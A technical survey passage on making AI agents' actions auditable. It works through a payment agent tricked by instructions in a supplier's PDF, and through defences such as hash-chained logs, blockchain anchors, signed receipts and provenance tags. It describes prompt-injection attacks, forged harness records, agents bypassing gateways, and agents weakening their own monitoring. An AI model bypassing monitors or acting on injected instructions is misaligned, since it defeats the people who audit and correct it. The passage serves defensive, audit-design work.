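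Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets strangers verify a log without first agreeing on a trusted party. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, which makes old records impractical to alter. The argument has some force, but readers still need to know which account on the blockchain publishes the company's roots. Otherwise the company could publish a second history from another account and choose between them later. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the company to announce its account separately, for instance in a signed document. Readers need that announcement before a dispute, so some prior arrangement is still necessary. Once they have it, a conflicting root from the same account is evidence of misconduct, and the earlier root counts.

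The same researchers consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for audits within one company. They say a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when two parties have already agreed on an auditor. Dana's company and its bank, for example, can name a timestamping service in their contract and exchange roots on a schedule. A blockchain makes more sense when the log's eventual reader is unknown, as when an agent damages the systems of a company that has never dealt with the agent's operator.

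### Testing the layers in the Flight Recorder

The Flight Recorder combines most of these methods. It links every event in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, typically of 100 events. It then joins the batches with a further chain:

`R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))`

M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, and R_t is the value that the recorder publishes on a blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer follows from the one before it. The published values contain no event data.

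When a batch doesn't fill its Merkle tree, the recorder repeats the last hash. A batch of three events therefore has the same root as a batch in which the third event appears twice, so one payment could look like two. The sequence number in each event record would expose the copy, so an auditor has to check the numbers as well as the root. Laurie and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing branches of unequal length in their trees.

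Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 computer-generated events at ten positions, of which eight were spread through the log and two were the last two entries. They added the layers one at a time and counted the positions at which a verifier noticed:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
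| Delete an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The chain missed only the change to the last entry, as the theory predicts, so "9 of 10" depends on which positions were tested and is not a detection rate to expect in practice. The chain would almost always detect a change to one of the 10,000 entries picked at random, but it would never detect an attacker changing the last entry to hide the latest action. The tampering also left the later hashes unchanged. If the attacker had recomputed them, the chain alone would not have detected any of the changes.

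The Merkle tree's perfect score depends on the set-up too. With 10,000 events and batches of 100, the last event completed a batch, so the recorder had already fixed that batch's hash. In a running log, up to 99 recent events may be waiting in an unfinished batch. An attacker who controls the machine can also rebuild a tree as easily as a chain if nobody outside the machine has a copy of the old root. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deletions from the end of the log after a break-in requires copies on other machines.

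The fork test compared the roots of a separately recorded second history with the published ones. All ten forks failed the comparison. Comparing against any root that the forger couldn't replace, such as one already delivered to the bank, would have given the same result. The experiment didn't include signed digests, timestamps or transparency logs, so it supports anchoring in general but doesn't show that a blockchain does it better.

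The delay was small. The table gives the recording time per event in microseconds, or millionths of a second:

| Layers in use | Median | Slowest 1% took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 | 31 |
| Structured events in CBOR | 6.0 | 10 |
| Hash chain added | 48.2 | 77 |
| Merkle tree added | 48.8 | 4,068 |
| Anchoring added | 47.6 | 30,021 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds per event in total, although the paper's abstract describes this as the added time. The increase over plain logging is 27.3 microseconds, which is lower partly because the full system uses the faster CBOR format. Compared with the same structured events without any protection, the chain, tree and anchoring add 41.6 microseconds. Either increase is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model. At 10,000 calls a day, 27.3 microseconds per call adds up to about a quarter of a second.

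The slowest events took about 30 milliseconds because the prototype paused after every hundredth event to build and sign the blockchain transaction. A production system could do this in the background. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real sessions of a programming agent, 38 events in total. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4, but that is too few events to show how it would perform under heavy load.

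### The cost and timing of anchors

Ethereum, a large public blockchain, charges for each transaction according to the computation it requires, measured in units called gas. Second-layer networks process transactions more cheaply and settle them on Ethereum in bulk. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test version of one such network and measured an average of 91,800 units of gas per anchor. They then assumed fees of 30 gwei per unit on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on the second layer, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, and a price of $2,500 per ether. For 100,000 events logged at one per second, this gives:

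| Events per batch | Longest wait for an anchor | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The second layer is 3,000 times cheaper only because the assumed fee is 3,000 times lower. The gas measurement is reliable, but a company should redo the calculation with current prices.

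Dana's company logs far fewer events, about one every nine seconds on average. Batches of 100 would close about every 14 minutes and cost 23 cents a day on the second layer or almost $690 on Ethereum. But batches would take longer to fill during quiet periods. If P made a payment at 02:00 and nothing else happened until the office opened, the entry would have no anchor for hours, and an administrator could edit it without contradicting any published root.

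The company should therefore close a batch after 100 entries or five minutes, whichever comes first. This would still cost less than a dollar a day on the second layer at the assumed fees. The company could also close a batch just before any large payment and hold the order until the anchor is in place. This would delay the payment briefly, but the entry for the proposed call would have outside protection before any money moved.

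Along with the payloads, the company has to keep the event records and their Merkle proofs, which nobody can recover from a root.

A dishonest company could delay its anchors until it had decided which history to publish. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting this requires an outside observer who watches for late anchors. The bank could automatically check that a new root arrives every five minutes, even when the log has no new entries, and ask about any gap the same day.

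## Choosing who signs the record, and catching actions that never reach it

Hash chains and anchors expose changes to an entry after the recorder has written it. They don't show whether the entry was true to begin with, or whether P made a payment that was never recorded. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a programming agent called aider. They altered its harness to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

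Ordinary software can leave gaps too. The harness of another programming agent, SWE-agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, and nothing in a record showed whether it was one of the 33. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, and in every one only the harness wrote the record.

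### Four places to record a tool call

Dana's company can record P's calls in four places, each with its own blind spots.

| Capture point | What it can record | How an action escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent framework | Prompts, model output, proposed calls and the results returned to the model | A bug leaves it out, or someone who controls the framework does |
| Gateway | Every call routed through it, and the policy decision | The agent uses a built-in tool or another network route |
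| Receiving tool | Every call that arrives, by any route, and what the tool did | The agent acts through a different tool |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network traffic on one machine | The action takes place elsewhere, or someone with full control of the machine stops the recording |

The framework has the most information about P's choices but the least protection. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) warns that a recorder inside the agent's process shares memory and environment variables with it, so a hijacked agent might reach the signing key. The paper proposes a separate process between the agent and its tools. This process hides the signing keys from the tool server and distinguishes calls that succeeded, failed, never ran because the request was invalid, or ended when the server crashed. It marks crashed calls as executed, but the bank may not have received the order, so the company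 would still have to ask the bank.

A gateway is harder to avoid if the operating system enforces it. In *Governed MCP* (2026), the agent runs in a sandbox and can reach the machine's services only through a gateway in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The gateway adds a record of every decision to a hash chain in less than a microsecond. However, the record contains only a hash of the arguments and no result. Records also go into a ring buffer, a fixed-size store that overwrites its oldest entries, so the company would have to copy them out before they are overwritten. Nian and colleagues measure separately whether an action appears in the record at all and whether its entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. This gateway would do better on the first measure than on the second.

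*AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel, to capture both the agent's encrypted traffic with its model and its requests to the operating system. It could therefore detect P editing a local file without calling any tool, but it couldn't detect what the bank did with an order. Keita and Homan add that a compromised operating system can give false readings to monitoring software running on it.

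Dana's case needs more than one capture point because the payment tool received the order but not R's summary, which contained the account number. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed architecture for investigating agents, puts recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations. Its message recorder would capture R's summary.

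P's closing report to Dana can't replace any of these. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A summary has to leave out most actions, so an action's absence from the report is no evidence that it didn't happen.

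### Why agents get no write access to logs

The Australian Signals Directorate's rule against giving agents write access to logs matters even for an agent that can only add entries. If P could add entries, instructions in the PDF might lead it to log that Dana had confirmed the new account. The hash chain would then protect that false entry just as it protects the true ones.

The company can follow the rule by having a separate component observe each call and write the entry, using an account that P cannot access. The company also needs to keep P away from the recorder's settings, since an agent that can't write to a log might still affect what goes into it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

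The rule protects the log from P, but it doesn't ensure that P's actions pass through the recorder. The agencies warn that tools may act outside a system's monitoring boundary. They recommend several independent monitors that check agents' reports against system logs.

### What a signature from the platform or its hardware proves

A signature on a log entry proves that someone with the key signed it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes this from proof that a person intended the specific action, which more cryptography can't provide. The signature's value therefore depends on what the signer could observe and whether it had a reason to lie.

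The platform that runs the agent is the easiest signer to set up. In *InterSAGE* (2026), the platform's kernel holds each agent's private key and signs on its behalf, so the agent's own code can't forge an entry. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), a local service signs a receipt for every tool call, with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the arguments and result. In 150 test episodes, the receipts allowed perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions 85% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary log monitoring. Gupta says an agent can't deny an action that has a signed receipt. That holds within the company, but the bank would have to trust the company, because the company controls the signing service.

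Special hardware can reduce the need for this trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that shields a program from the machine's administrator. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a measurement of the program so that an outsider can check which code is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) puts a public wrapper program in such an environment and runs the developer's private agent under its control. The wrapper handles the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. For each response, the user receives a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the input and response.

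The bank could use this design to check that the company had run the agreed wrapper. But the hash covers the final response, not each tool call, so the wrapper would also have to sign the payment order.

Tools can use attestation too. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this hardware, describes Omega, a system that checks policy inside the protected environment before each tool call. In Omega's evaluation, tool servers without attestation were trivial to impersonate. A receipt from a fake payment tool would be useless, so P's company has to verify the signer before relying on the signature.

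### aiAuthZ: keys, policy and log on another machine

In aiAuthZ, the gateway runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Dana's payment would go through these steps:

1. Dana's software uses her secret key to compute a MAC over her user name, the session, a hash of her message, a random one-time value and the time.
2. The gateway checks the MAC, rejects a repeated one-time value, and by default requires the time to be within a 300-second window. It then ties the session to Dana.
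3. P's harness submits the proposed payment with the identifier of Dana's latest verified message.
4. The gateway checks whether Dana's role permits the tool and whether the arguments and the rate of calls are within policy.
5. The gateway adds its decision to a hash-chained log and returns "allow" or "deny".

By default, the harness then makes the payment itself. The log therefore proves that the gateway allowed a payment, but not that anyone made it. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards the call and supplies the credentials. The company should use that mode for payments, because the gateway can then record the result too.

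Kodathala assumes that an attacker can put any text in front of the model, replay old messages and try to take over sessions, but can't obtain users' keys or break into the gateway. Under these assumptions, putting Dana's name on instructions in a PDF doesn't give them her authority. An injection during Dana's own task is harder to stop, because the resulting request reaches the gateway under her real authority. Only a rule that checks the request's arguments, for example against a list of known payees, would block the payment.

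In tests with eight attack scenarios, the models that ran through all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool, but as Kodathala acknowledges, this follows directly from a policy that forbids those tools. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. A banking test is closer to Dana's case. A list of known payees helped the gateway block all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Dana's company would have the same problem whenever a supplier really did change banks. None of these tests measured whether the log was complete.

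The largest gap is that an agent can bypass the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. A program can scan for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger remedy is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep every credential in the gateway, so that calls by any other route cannot authenticate.

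The gateway also holds a copy of Dana's secret key, so whoever runs it could fabricate a message from her. The log may be enough for the company's own auditors, but the bank shouldn't rely on it. A signature from a private key that only Dana holds would fix this. The receipts that aiAuthZ issues as QR codes have the same weakness. They verified in 94% of tests across eight kinds of handling, including compression and screenshots, but they certify Dana's message, not the payment.

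### Notarized Agents: a receipt from the service that acted

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the signing key to the service that receives the call. The protocol, Sello, is meant for an owner whose agent runs on someone else's machines. Suppose that a vendor hosts P for Dana's company and that the bank takes part:

1. The company gives P a signed authorisation token that contains the company's public encryption key.
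2. P presents the token with the payment order. The bank verifies the token, then carries out or refuses the order.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt to the company's key, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public transparency log.
5. The company searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the bank's signature and the proof that the log contains the receipt, and decrypts it.

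The vendor can't substitute its own encryption key, because that would invalidate the token's signature. The design assumes that an attacker may control both P and the vendor's machines and alter every record there, but has neither the service's signing key nor the owner's decryption key. It also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest.

A receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 milliseconds to verify. At 10,000 calls a day, the services would use about 4.5 seconds of computing time to create 4.7 megabytes of receipts. These figures come from a laptop with a simulated log, so they exclude network delays. Figuera measured the protocol's computing time and storage but didn't test it against attacks.

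Several failures would leave the company with a false or incomplete history:

- **No call, no receipt.** If P acts only through services that don't take part, the log stays empty, as it would if P had done nothing.
- **Collusion.** The bank and the vendor could agree on a false receipt. A payment that involves several independent services is harder to fake, because each should have its own receipt.
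- **Replay.** A dishonest service can sign an old event again. Sello treats receipts that match to the second as one event, but the service could change the time.
- **Incomplete search results.** The log's operator could return ten receipts out of twenty, and all ten would verify. The company would have to download the whole log, search several logs, or use one that signs a statement that its results are complete.

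If the company runs P itself, the encryption also means that an insurer would need the company's help to read the receipts, and the company might be the party under suspicion. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator as well, but has not built this.

Services may refuse to sign. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and sees no reason for a service to volunteer, though a legal duty or a link to payment settlement could give it one. Dana's company can ask for receipts in its contract with the bank. If the bank refuses, its ordinary statements and transaction records still document the payments from outside the company, but without a signature on each call.

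Most other receipt protocols leave the signing key with the agent's side. According to Figuera, the platform signs in Agent Receipts, the agent signs in the Agent Passport System, and a gateway or proxy under the operator's control signs in Pipelock, AgentROA and Attested Intelligence's product. In an IETF draft by Farley, whoever runs the proxy signs. Signet is closer to Sello because the tool server can sign its responses with its own key, although Figuera's comparison table does not reflect this. *The Agent Record* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, adds witnesses who countersign an agent's log. A witness that receives only the log can confirm the log's history, but not that the logged actions took place.

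### A formal test for the signers

Keita and Homan define agent non-repudiation for a chosen set of actions, such as all tool calls and messages between agents. A rule D selects them. For every executed action x_k with D(x_k) = 1, the record must contain an entry e_k that binds together:

```
identity   a_k          the agent that performed the action
content    (in_k, out_k) the inputs and outputs observed at the time
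position   k            the action's place in the order of the session
```

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, later denies or changes any of these, a checker must reject the record and locate the altered entry. When agents work in parallel, the entries need not form a single sequence, but each must still name its agent.

The definition also requires completeness, meaning that no selected action can take effect before its entry exists. Telling P to log its payments doesn't meet this requirement, because P could pay and skip the entry. An entry written before the payment can't contain the bank's response, so in practice each payment needs one entry for the order and another for the result.

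| Signer | Identity | Content | Position | Actions that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | Yes, if the operator is honest | Yes, if the operator is honest | Yes, with an outside anchor | Anything the platform doesn't report |
| Gateway, as in aiAuthZ | User and agent program, but P and R look alike if they share one | Arguments, and results if it forwards the call | Yes, with an outside anchor | Calls by another route |
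| Receiving service, as in Sello | The token, and P only if no other agent uses it | Hashes of input and output | Time, but no session order | Calls to services that don't take part |
| Attested hardware, as in Proof-of-Guardrail | The wrapper, but not P | Hash of the input and final response | No order between responses | Anything outside the wrapper |

None of these signers meets the whole definition alone, so for payments the company should combine two. The gateway can record P's identity and the order of the calls, and the payment tool or bank can sign what it received and did. Both entries need the same call identifier so that an investigator can match them.

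Keita and Homan's own system, K-Veritas, commits an entry before each selected action. But the component that writes the entries runs on the operator's machine, and the outside server that signs the log receives only hashes. Keita and Homan concede that software alone can't defeat someone who controls the operating system or hardware, so the guarantee is weaker against the operator than the definition requires.

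### Finding three missing payment calls

Suppose the payment tool records 1,204 calls from P in a month, while P's log contains 1,201. The log could be missing more than three calls. If it omitted five and included two that never reached the tool, the difference would still be three. An auditor therefore has to match individual calls in both directions, to find calls missing from P's log and logged calls that the tool has no record of. The logged calls with no match may be false entries, or they may have failed on the way to the tool.

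To make this possible, the harness gives every payment call an identifier and a sequence number, and the payment tool stores both. If the harness resends a call, it keeps the same identifier and number. The auditor finds these differences:

| Payment tool's record | P's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number 417, identifier `c-7f20` | No entry; the log jumps from 416 to 418 | The recorder lost the entry or someone removed it |
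| Number 882, identifier `c-a913`, received twice | One entry | The harness resent the call after a timeout |
| P's credential, but no number or identifier | No entry and no gap | P bypassed the harness, or someone else used its credential |

The totals now agree. The harness numbered 1,202 calls, and its log contains all of them except number 417. The tool received all 1,202 numbered calls, one of them twice, plus the unnumbered call.

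The gap at 417 is visible in P's log even without the tool's record. The repeated identifier gives the auditor a reason to check whether the bank paid twice. The unnumbered call appears only in the tool's record, which doesn't show who made it. The gateway listed the fourth email but the agent's log did not, so Zhao leaves the verdict open until another record, such as a client identifier logged by the gateway, identifies the sender.

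In Sardianos and colleagues' architecture, recorders outside the agents assign the sequence numbers, so a missing entry raises an alarm as soon as the next one arrives. A dishonest recorder could renumber the later entries to close the gap. Its record would then differ from the payment tool's on every call after 416, unless the same people controlled both records. The architecture therefore relies on records from more than one organisation to expose collusion.

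Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison with a ledger kept outside the harness. With rules fixed before the runs, it caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. On another set of records in five formats, it caught 109 of 115. Reading the record alone worked much less well. In a separate set, one model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while a human panel flagged 37% and 10%. The comparison had the advantage of an honest ledger, and each altered record differed from the original in only one place.

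### Actions that no independent party sees

Even if both totals had been 1,204, the company couldn't conclude that P had made only 1,204 payments. P might have paid through another provider, or changed a local file without involving any outside service. Such an action would be missing from both records, so reconciliation would not reveal it.

Zhao proves that no method of reading the same records can remove this doubt. P may have taken only the logged actions, or it may also have taken a forbidden action that it didn't log and that no independent party recorded. The records are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same verdict. A verdict that P followed the policy would be wrong in the second case.

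Proving a violation can be much easier. If the records establish that P itself made a payment, and a complete list of approvals doesn't include it, that one payment shows that P broke a rule requiring approval. The unnumbered call wouldn't be enough, because its sender is unknown. To show that P always followed the rule, the company needs evidence that every payment had to pass an independent recorder.

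The company can reduce what P can do unseen by keeping payment credentials at the gateway, blocking other network routes and recording local file changes from the operating system. Sardianos and colleagues also recommend publishing, before the agents start work, a signed list of which known channels have recorders and which don't. If P later acts through a channel listed as having no recorder, an investigator will know that the company never collected that evidence, rather than suspecting that someone deleted it.

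## Tagging inputs by source and carrying the tags forward

Even a complete log that matches the bank's records wouldn't show where the account number in Dana's payment came from. Entry E-9041 lists R's summary and the invoice list as inputs, but it doesn't show which of them supplied the number, or that R had copied it from a PDF. To record this, the company has to tag each piece of data when it arrives, along with everything its agents make from that data.

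### The contents of a tag

The tag for the PDF might look like this:

```
tag          tag-310
content      invoice-2217.pdf, sha256:4b8d...
source       attachment to email from billing@supplier.example
received     14:05:12
trust        external
attached by  mail tool 3.1
```

The hash ties the tag to one exact file. The last line matters because a compromised mail tool could label the PDF as Dana's own upload. The trust level describes the source, not whether the content is true. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels, from highest to lowest: trusted (values set by the agent's own software), user, tool output and external.

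Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, list five routes by which harmful content can reach an agent. The company needs to attach a tag on each of them:

| Route | What attaches the tag | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Chat interface, after login | User |
| Retrieved document | The tool that fetches it | External, unless the company wrote it |
| Tool result | A wrapper around the tool | Tool output, or external if the tool passes on outside text |
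| Memory entry | Memory store | The level stored with the entry |
| Message from another agent | Harness | The lowest level among the sender's inputs |

One tag for a whole tool result can be too coarse. In an email, for instance, the company's mail server sets the arrival time but the sender writes the body. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore let a tool label each field of its result separately.

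The company can store this information in a standard form. W3C PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes the history of data in terms of entities (the data), activities (the processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). In its notation, R's part in the payment would be:

```
used(read-mail, pdf)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, read-mail)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, pdf)
wasAssociatedWith(read-mail, R)
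actedOnBehalfOf(R, P)
```

The first three lines trace the data, and the other two record who did the work and for whom. The standard doesn't define a trust level, but it allows extensions. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends it to AI agents, because earlier extensions for software agents lack concepts that current agents need.

A derivation link shows that content passed from one item to another, but not that the content justified anything. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Similarly, the PDF led P to pay the account ending in 7731, but it is not evidence that the account belongs to the supplier.

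### Keeping tags out of the model's reach

A tag inside the text of R's summary would be as easy to falsify as a log that R could write to, because instructions in the PDF could get R to change it. The harness should keep tags in separate fields that no model can write to. Costa and colleagues' harness does this, and it computes the tag on a model's output from the tags on the model's inputs, regardless of what the output contains.

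The harness can still show the model a copy of the tag. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that places each stored note in the prompt between markers with its identifier and trust level. Before a sensitive tool call, a separate check reads the markers and ignores the model's account of its sources. Looking up the trust level in the memory store would be safer, because an attacker might find a way to imitate the markers.

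The company also has to keep the table that links identifiers to records. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, studied 64 saved runs of agents on simulated banking tasks. The agents had cited their inputs by short identifiers such as `in-3`, and the researchers asked two language models which records those citations referred to. In 28 cases the answer depended on a table the researchers had withheld. Anthropic's Sonnet named a record anyway in 26 of the 28. It was right in 22, but the evidence it had been given did not support its answers. An investigator who relied on such a guess could not defend it if the bank challenged it.

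Tags need the same protection as other log entries, so the company should put them in the hash-chained log. Wang and colleagues found that the research they surveyed seldom reported tamper-evident traces.

### Combining tags

When an agent or tool makes something from several inputs, the result takes all of their sources and the lowest of their trust levels. If S is a set of sources and t a trust level, the core of Fan and colleagues' rule is:

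`merge((S1, t1), (S2, t2)) = (S1 ∪ S2, min(t1, t2))`

For R's summary, this gives:

```
P's request to R     {Dana}                user
supplier's email     {email}               external
PDF                  {PDF}                 external
R's summary          {Dana, email, PDF}    external
```

Ordinary processing can add sources and lower the trust level, but it can never remove sources or raise the level. If R summarizes the PDF in its own words, the summary is still external.

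The rule becomes less informative as prompts grow. Suppose P's prompt holds 12 items: its standing instructions, Dana's request, the invoice list, eight supplier records and R's summary. Any of these could affect any word the model produces, and the harness can't inspect the model to find out which ones did. The invoice number, the amount and the account number all inherit 12 sources and the level "external". An investigator learns only that the summary was one of many things P might have used. A rule against payments with external sources would also block every payment P tried to make after reading the summary, including legitimate ones.

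Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure how much enforcing the labels reduces task completion. In this benchmark, agents do office, travel, banking and chat tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data. A simple agent with one label for its whole prompt completed 98.8% of the banking tasks when nothing enforced the labels. With enforcement, it completed 37.5%, even though no attack was under way.

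*APPA* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, which is to carry forward tags only from inputs that probably influenced the output. If the estimate wrongly excludes an input, the record omits a real source. Costa and colleagues mention a safer version, in which the harness reruns the model with only the selected inputs and uses the new output. The shorter tag is then justified because the model had no other inputs when it produced that output.

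Tracking each argument of the payment separately would give the investigator much more:

| Argument | Value | Source | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | INV-2217 | Invoice list | Tool output |
| Amount | 48,000.00 EUR | Invoice list | Tool output |
| Account | ...7731 | PDF, through R's summary | External |

The last row requires some component to track that the number came from the PDF and nothing else R had read. If R reads 20 emails in one prompt and writes a free-form summary, the link between each statement and its source emails is lost.

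### Hiding untrusted data from the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, preserves this knowledge by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's prompt. If P used FIDES and read the mail itself, the payment would go like this:

1. The mail tool returns the PDF with the label "untrusted".
2. The harness stores the text in a variable, `#mail_0`, and puts only the variable's name in the prompt.
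3. P's model asks a second, quarantined model to extract the account number from `#mail_0`. The quarantined model can read the text but cannot call tools. The harness stores its answer in `#answer_0`, which is also untrusted.
4. P's model requests `create_payment("INV-2217", 48000, #answer_0)`.
5. The harness replaces the variable with the number and checks the labels against the company's policy. It then makes or refuses the payment.

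The PDF is the only untrusted source in the number's tag, because it was the only untrusted text in the quarantined model's input. FIDES also attaches confidentiality labels, which list who may read the data. Combined data may go only to people allowed to read every part of it. An integrity label can similarly list everyone who could have written the data, which would help an investigator more than the word "untrusted" alone.

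Whether FIDES stops the fraud depends on the policy. The PDF affected only one argument of the call, not P's decision to make a payment, so a policy that checks only how P chose the call would let the payment through. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter kind of policy for a messaging tool, which requires the recipient, but not the message, to come from trusted data. The company needs a similar rule for account numbers.

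In AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against the simple agent and 21 times against FIDES without policy checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. Costa and colleagues left out cases that they judged harmless or that the benchmark had misjudged, including some in which the injected text altered wording but not the agent's plan. They also labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack targets. A company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, so it can't count on the same result.

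The protection cost many completed tasks, again measured without attacks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with checks completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for the simple agent with checks. Some of its failures were intended, because several banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the simple agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle variables better.

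CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further in separating planning from untrusted data. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains, its privileged model writes a program and never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data and only returns values. For Dana's request, the program might be:

```
invoice = get_invoice("INV-2217")
mail    = read_mail(invoice.supplier)
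account = ask_quarantined("Which account should we pay?",
                          mail.attachment)
create_payment(invoice.number, invoice.amount, account)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line, so when a line produces the value of `account`, it can tag that value with the attachment as its source. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the interpreter accepts a restricted form of Python and checks the labels when each tool call runs. According to *PACE* (2026), the main difference in how the two systems work is that CaMeL derives its plan from the trusted request, while FIDES relies on trusted wrappers and on labels that follow the data.

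The interpreter can still miss a source. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, reports that a variable may stay labelled as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined its value. Suppose the supplier has two accounts on the company's register:

```
account = register.first_account
if attachment_mentions_new_bank:
    account = register.second_account
```

If the PDF attachment doesn't mention a new bank, the second assignment never runs, and the interpreter may list only the register as the source of `account`, even though the PDF's author decided which account P would use. The multi-agent version has the same flaw.

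FIDES has a comparable limit by design. Costa and colleagues prove that it controls direct flows of data, but it doesn't track influence through the agent's decisions because they consider enforcing that too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus* adds that CaMeL has no such proof.

### Checking the source of each argument

Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, lets the agent read untrusted text but checks each argument just before a call. It gives every argument a role, such as "target" for a recipient or "content" for the body of a message, and each role has a minimum trust level. The account number in Dana's payment is a target, so it must come from the user or a trusted value. PACT would therefore refuse the number from the PDF. The PDF could still supply a payment reference if the company classed that argument as content.

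PACT also keeps the sources from earlier steps. In a controlled test, it stopped every attack when it kept this history and 80% when it didn't. It missed the rest because, without the history, a value that had passed through another tool looked as if it had originated there.

Fan and colleagues tested PACT, FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo with five models. For three of them, the table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed and, in brackets, how many of 27 attacks failed:

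| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% (26) | 50.5% (26) | 29.9% (27) | 38.1% (27) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% (26) | 48.5% (26) | 28.9% (27) | 42.3% (27) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% (24) | 55.7% (24) | 30.9% (27) | 46.4% (27) |

PACT completed more tasks than CaMeL at the same level of security. But at least 24 of the 27 attacks failed even without a defence, so the test is poor evidence about which system is safest. The test also comes from PACT's designers, who describe FIDES and CaMeL as judging whole calls, although FIDES labels each argument and can apply a different rule to each. For the other two models, PACT's security is 96.3% in the paper's text but 100% in its table.

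To work out where each value came from, PACT first looks for an exact match with something the user wrote or with a trusted value, then for a match with an earlier tool result. If both fail, it tries rules for common transformations and may query a language model. On 20 real tools, PACT identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time and the argument's role 87.1% of the time. It can refuse a call when a result is uncertain, which limits the damage from these errors. But it gets more than one source in five wrong, which is a serious problem for an investigator because each error could point to the wrong file.

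The reasoning bottleneck in Fan and colleagues' title refers to these errors in inferring sources and roles. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a deeper problem with FIDES, which is that labels on sources and destinations don't capture dependence that arises inside the model's reasoning. Suppose the PDF contained no account number but persuaded P to pay a different supplier from the register. The account number would match the register exactly, so a system that matches values would list the register as its source and leave out the PDF.

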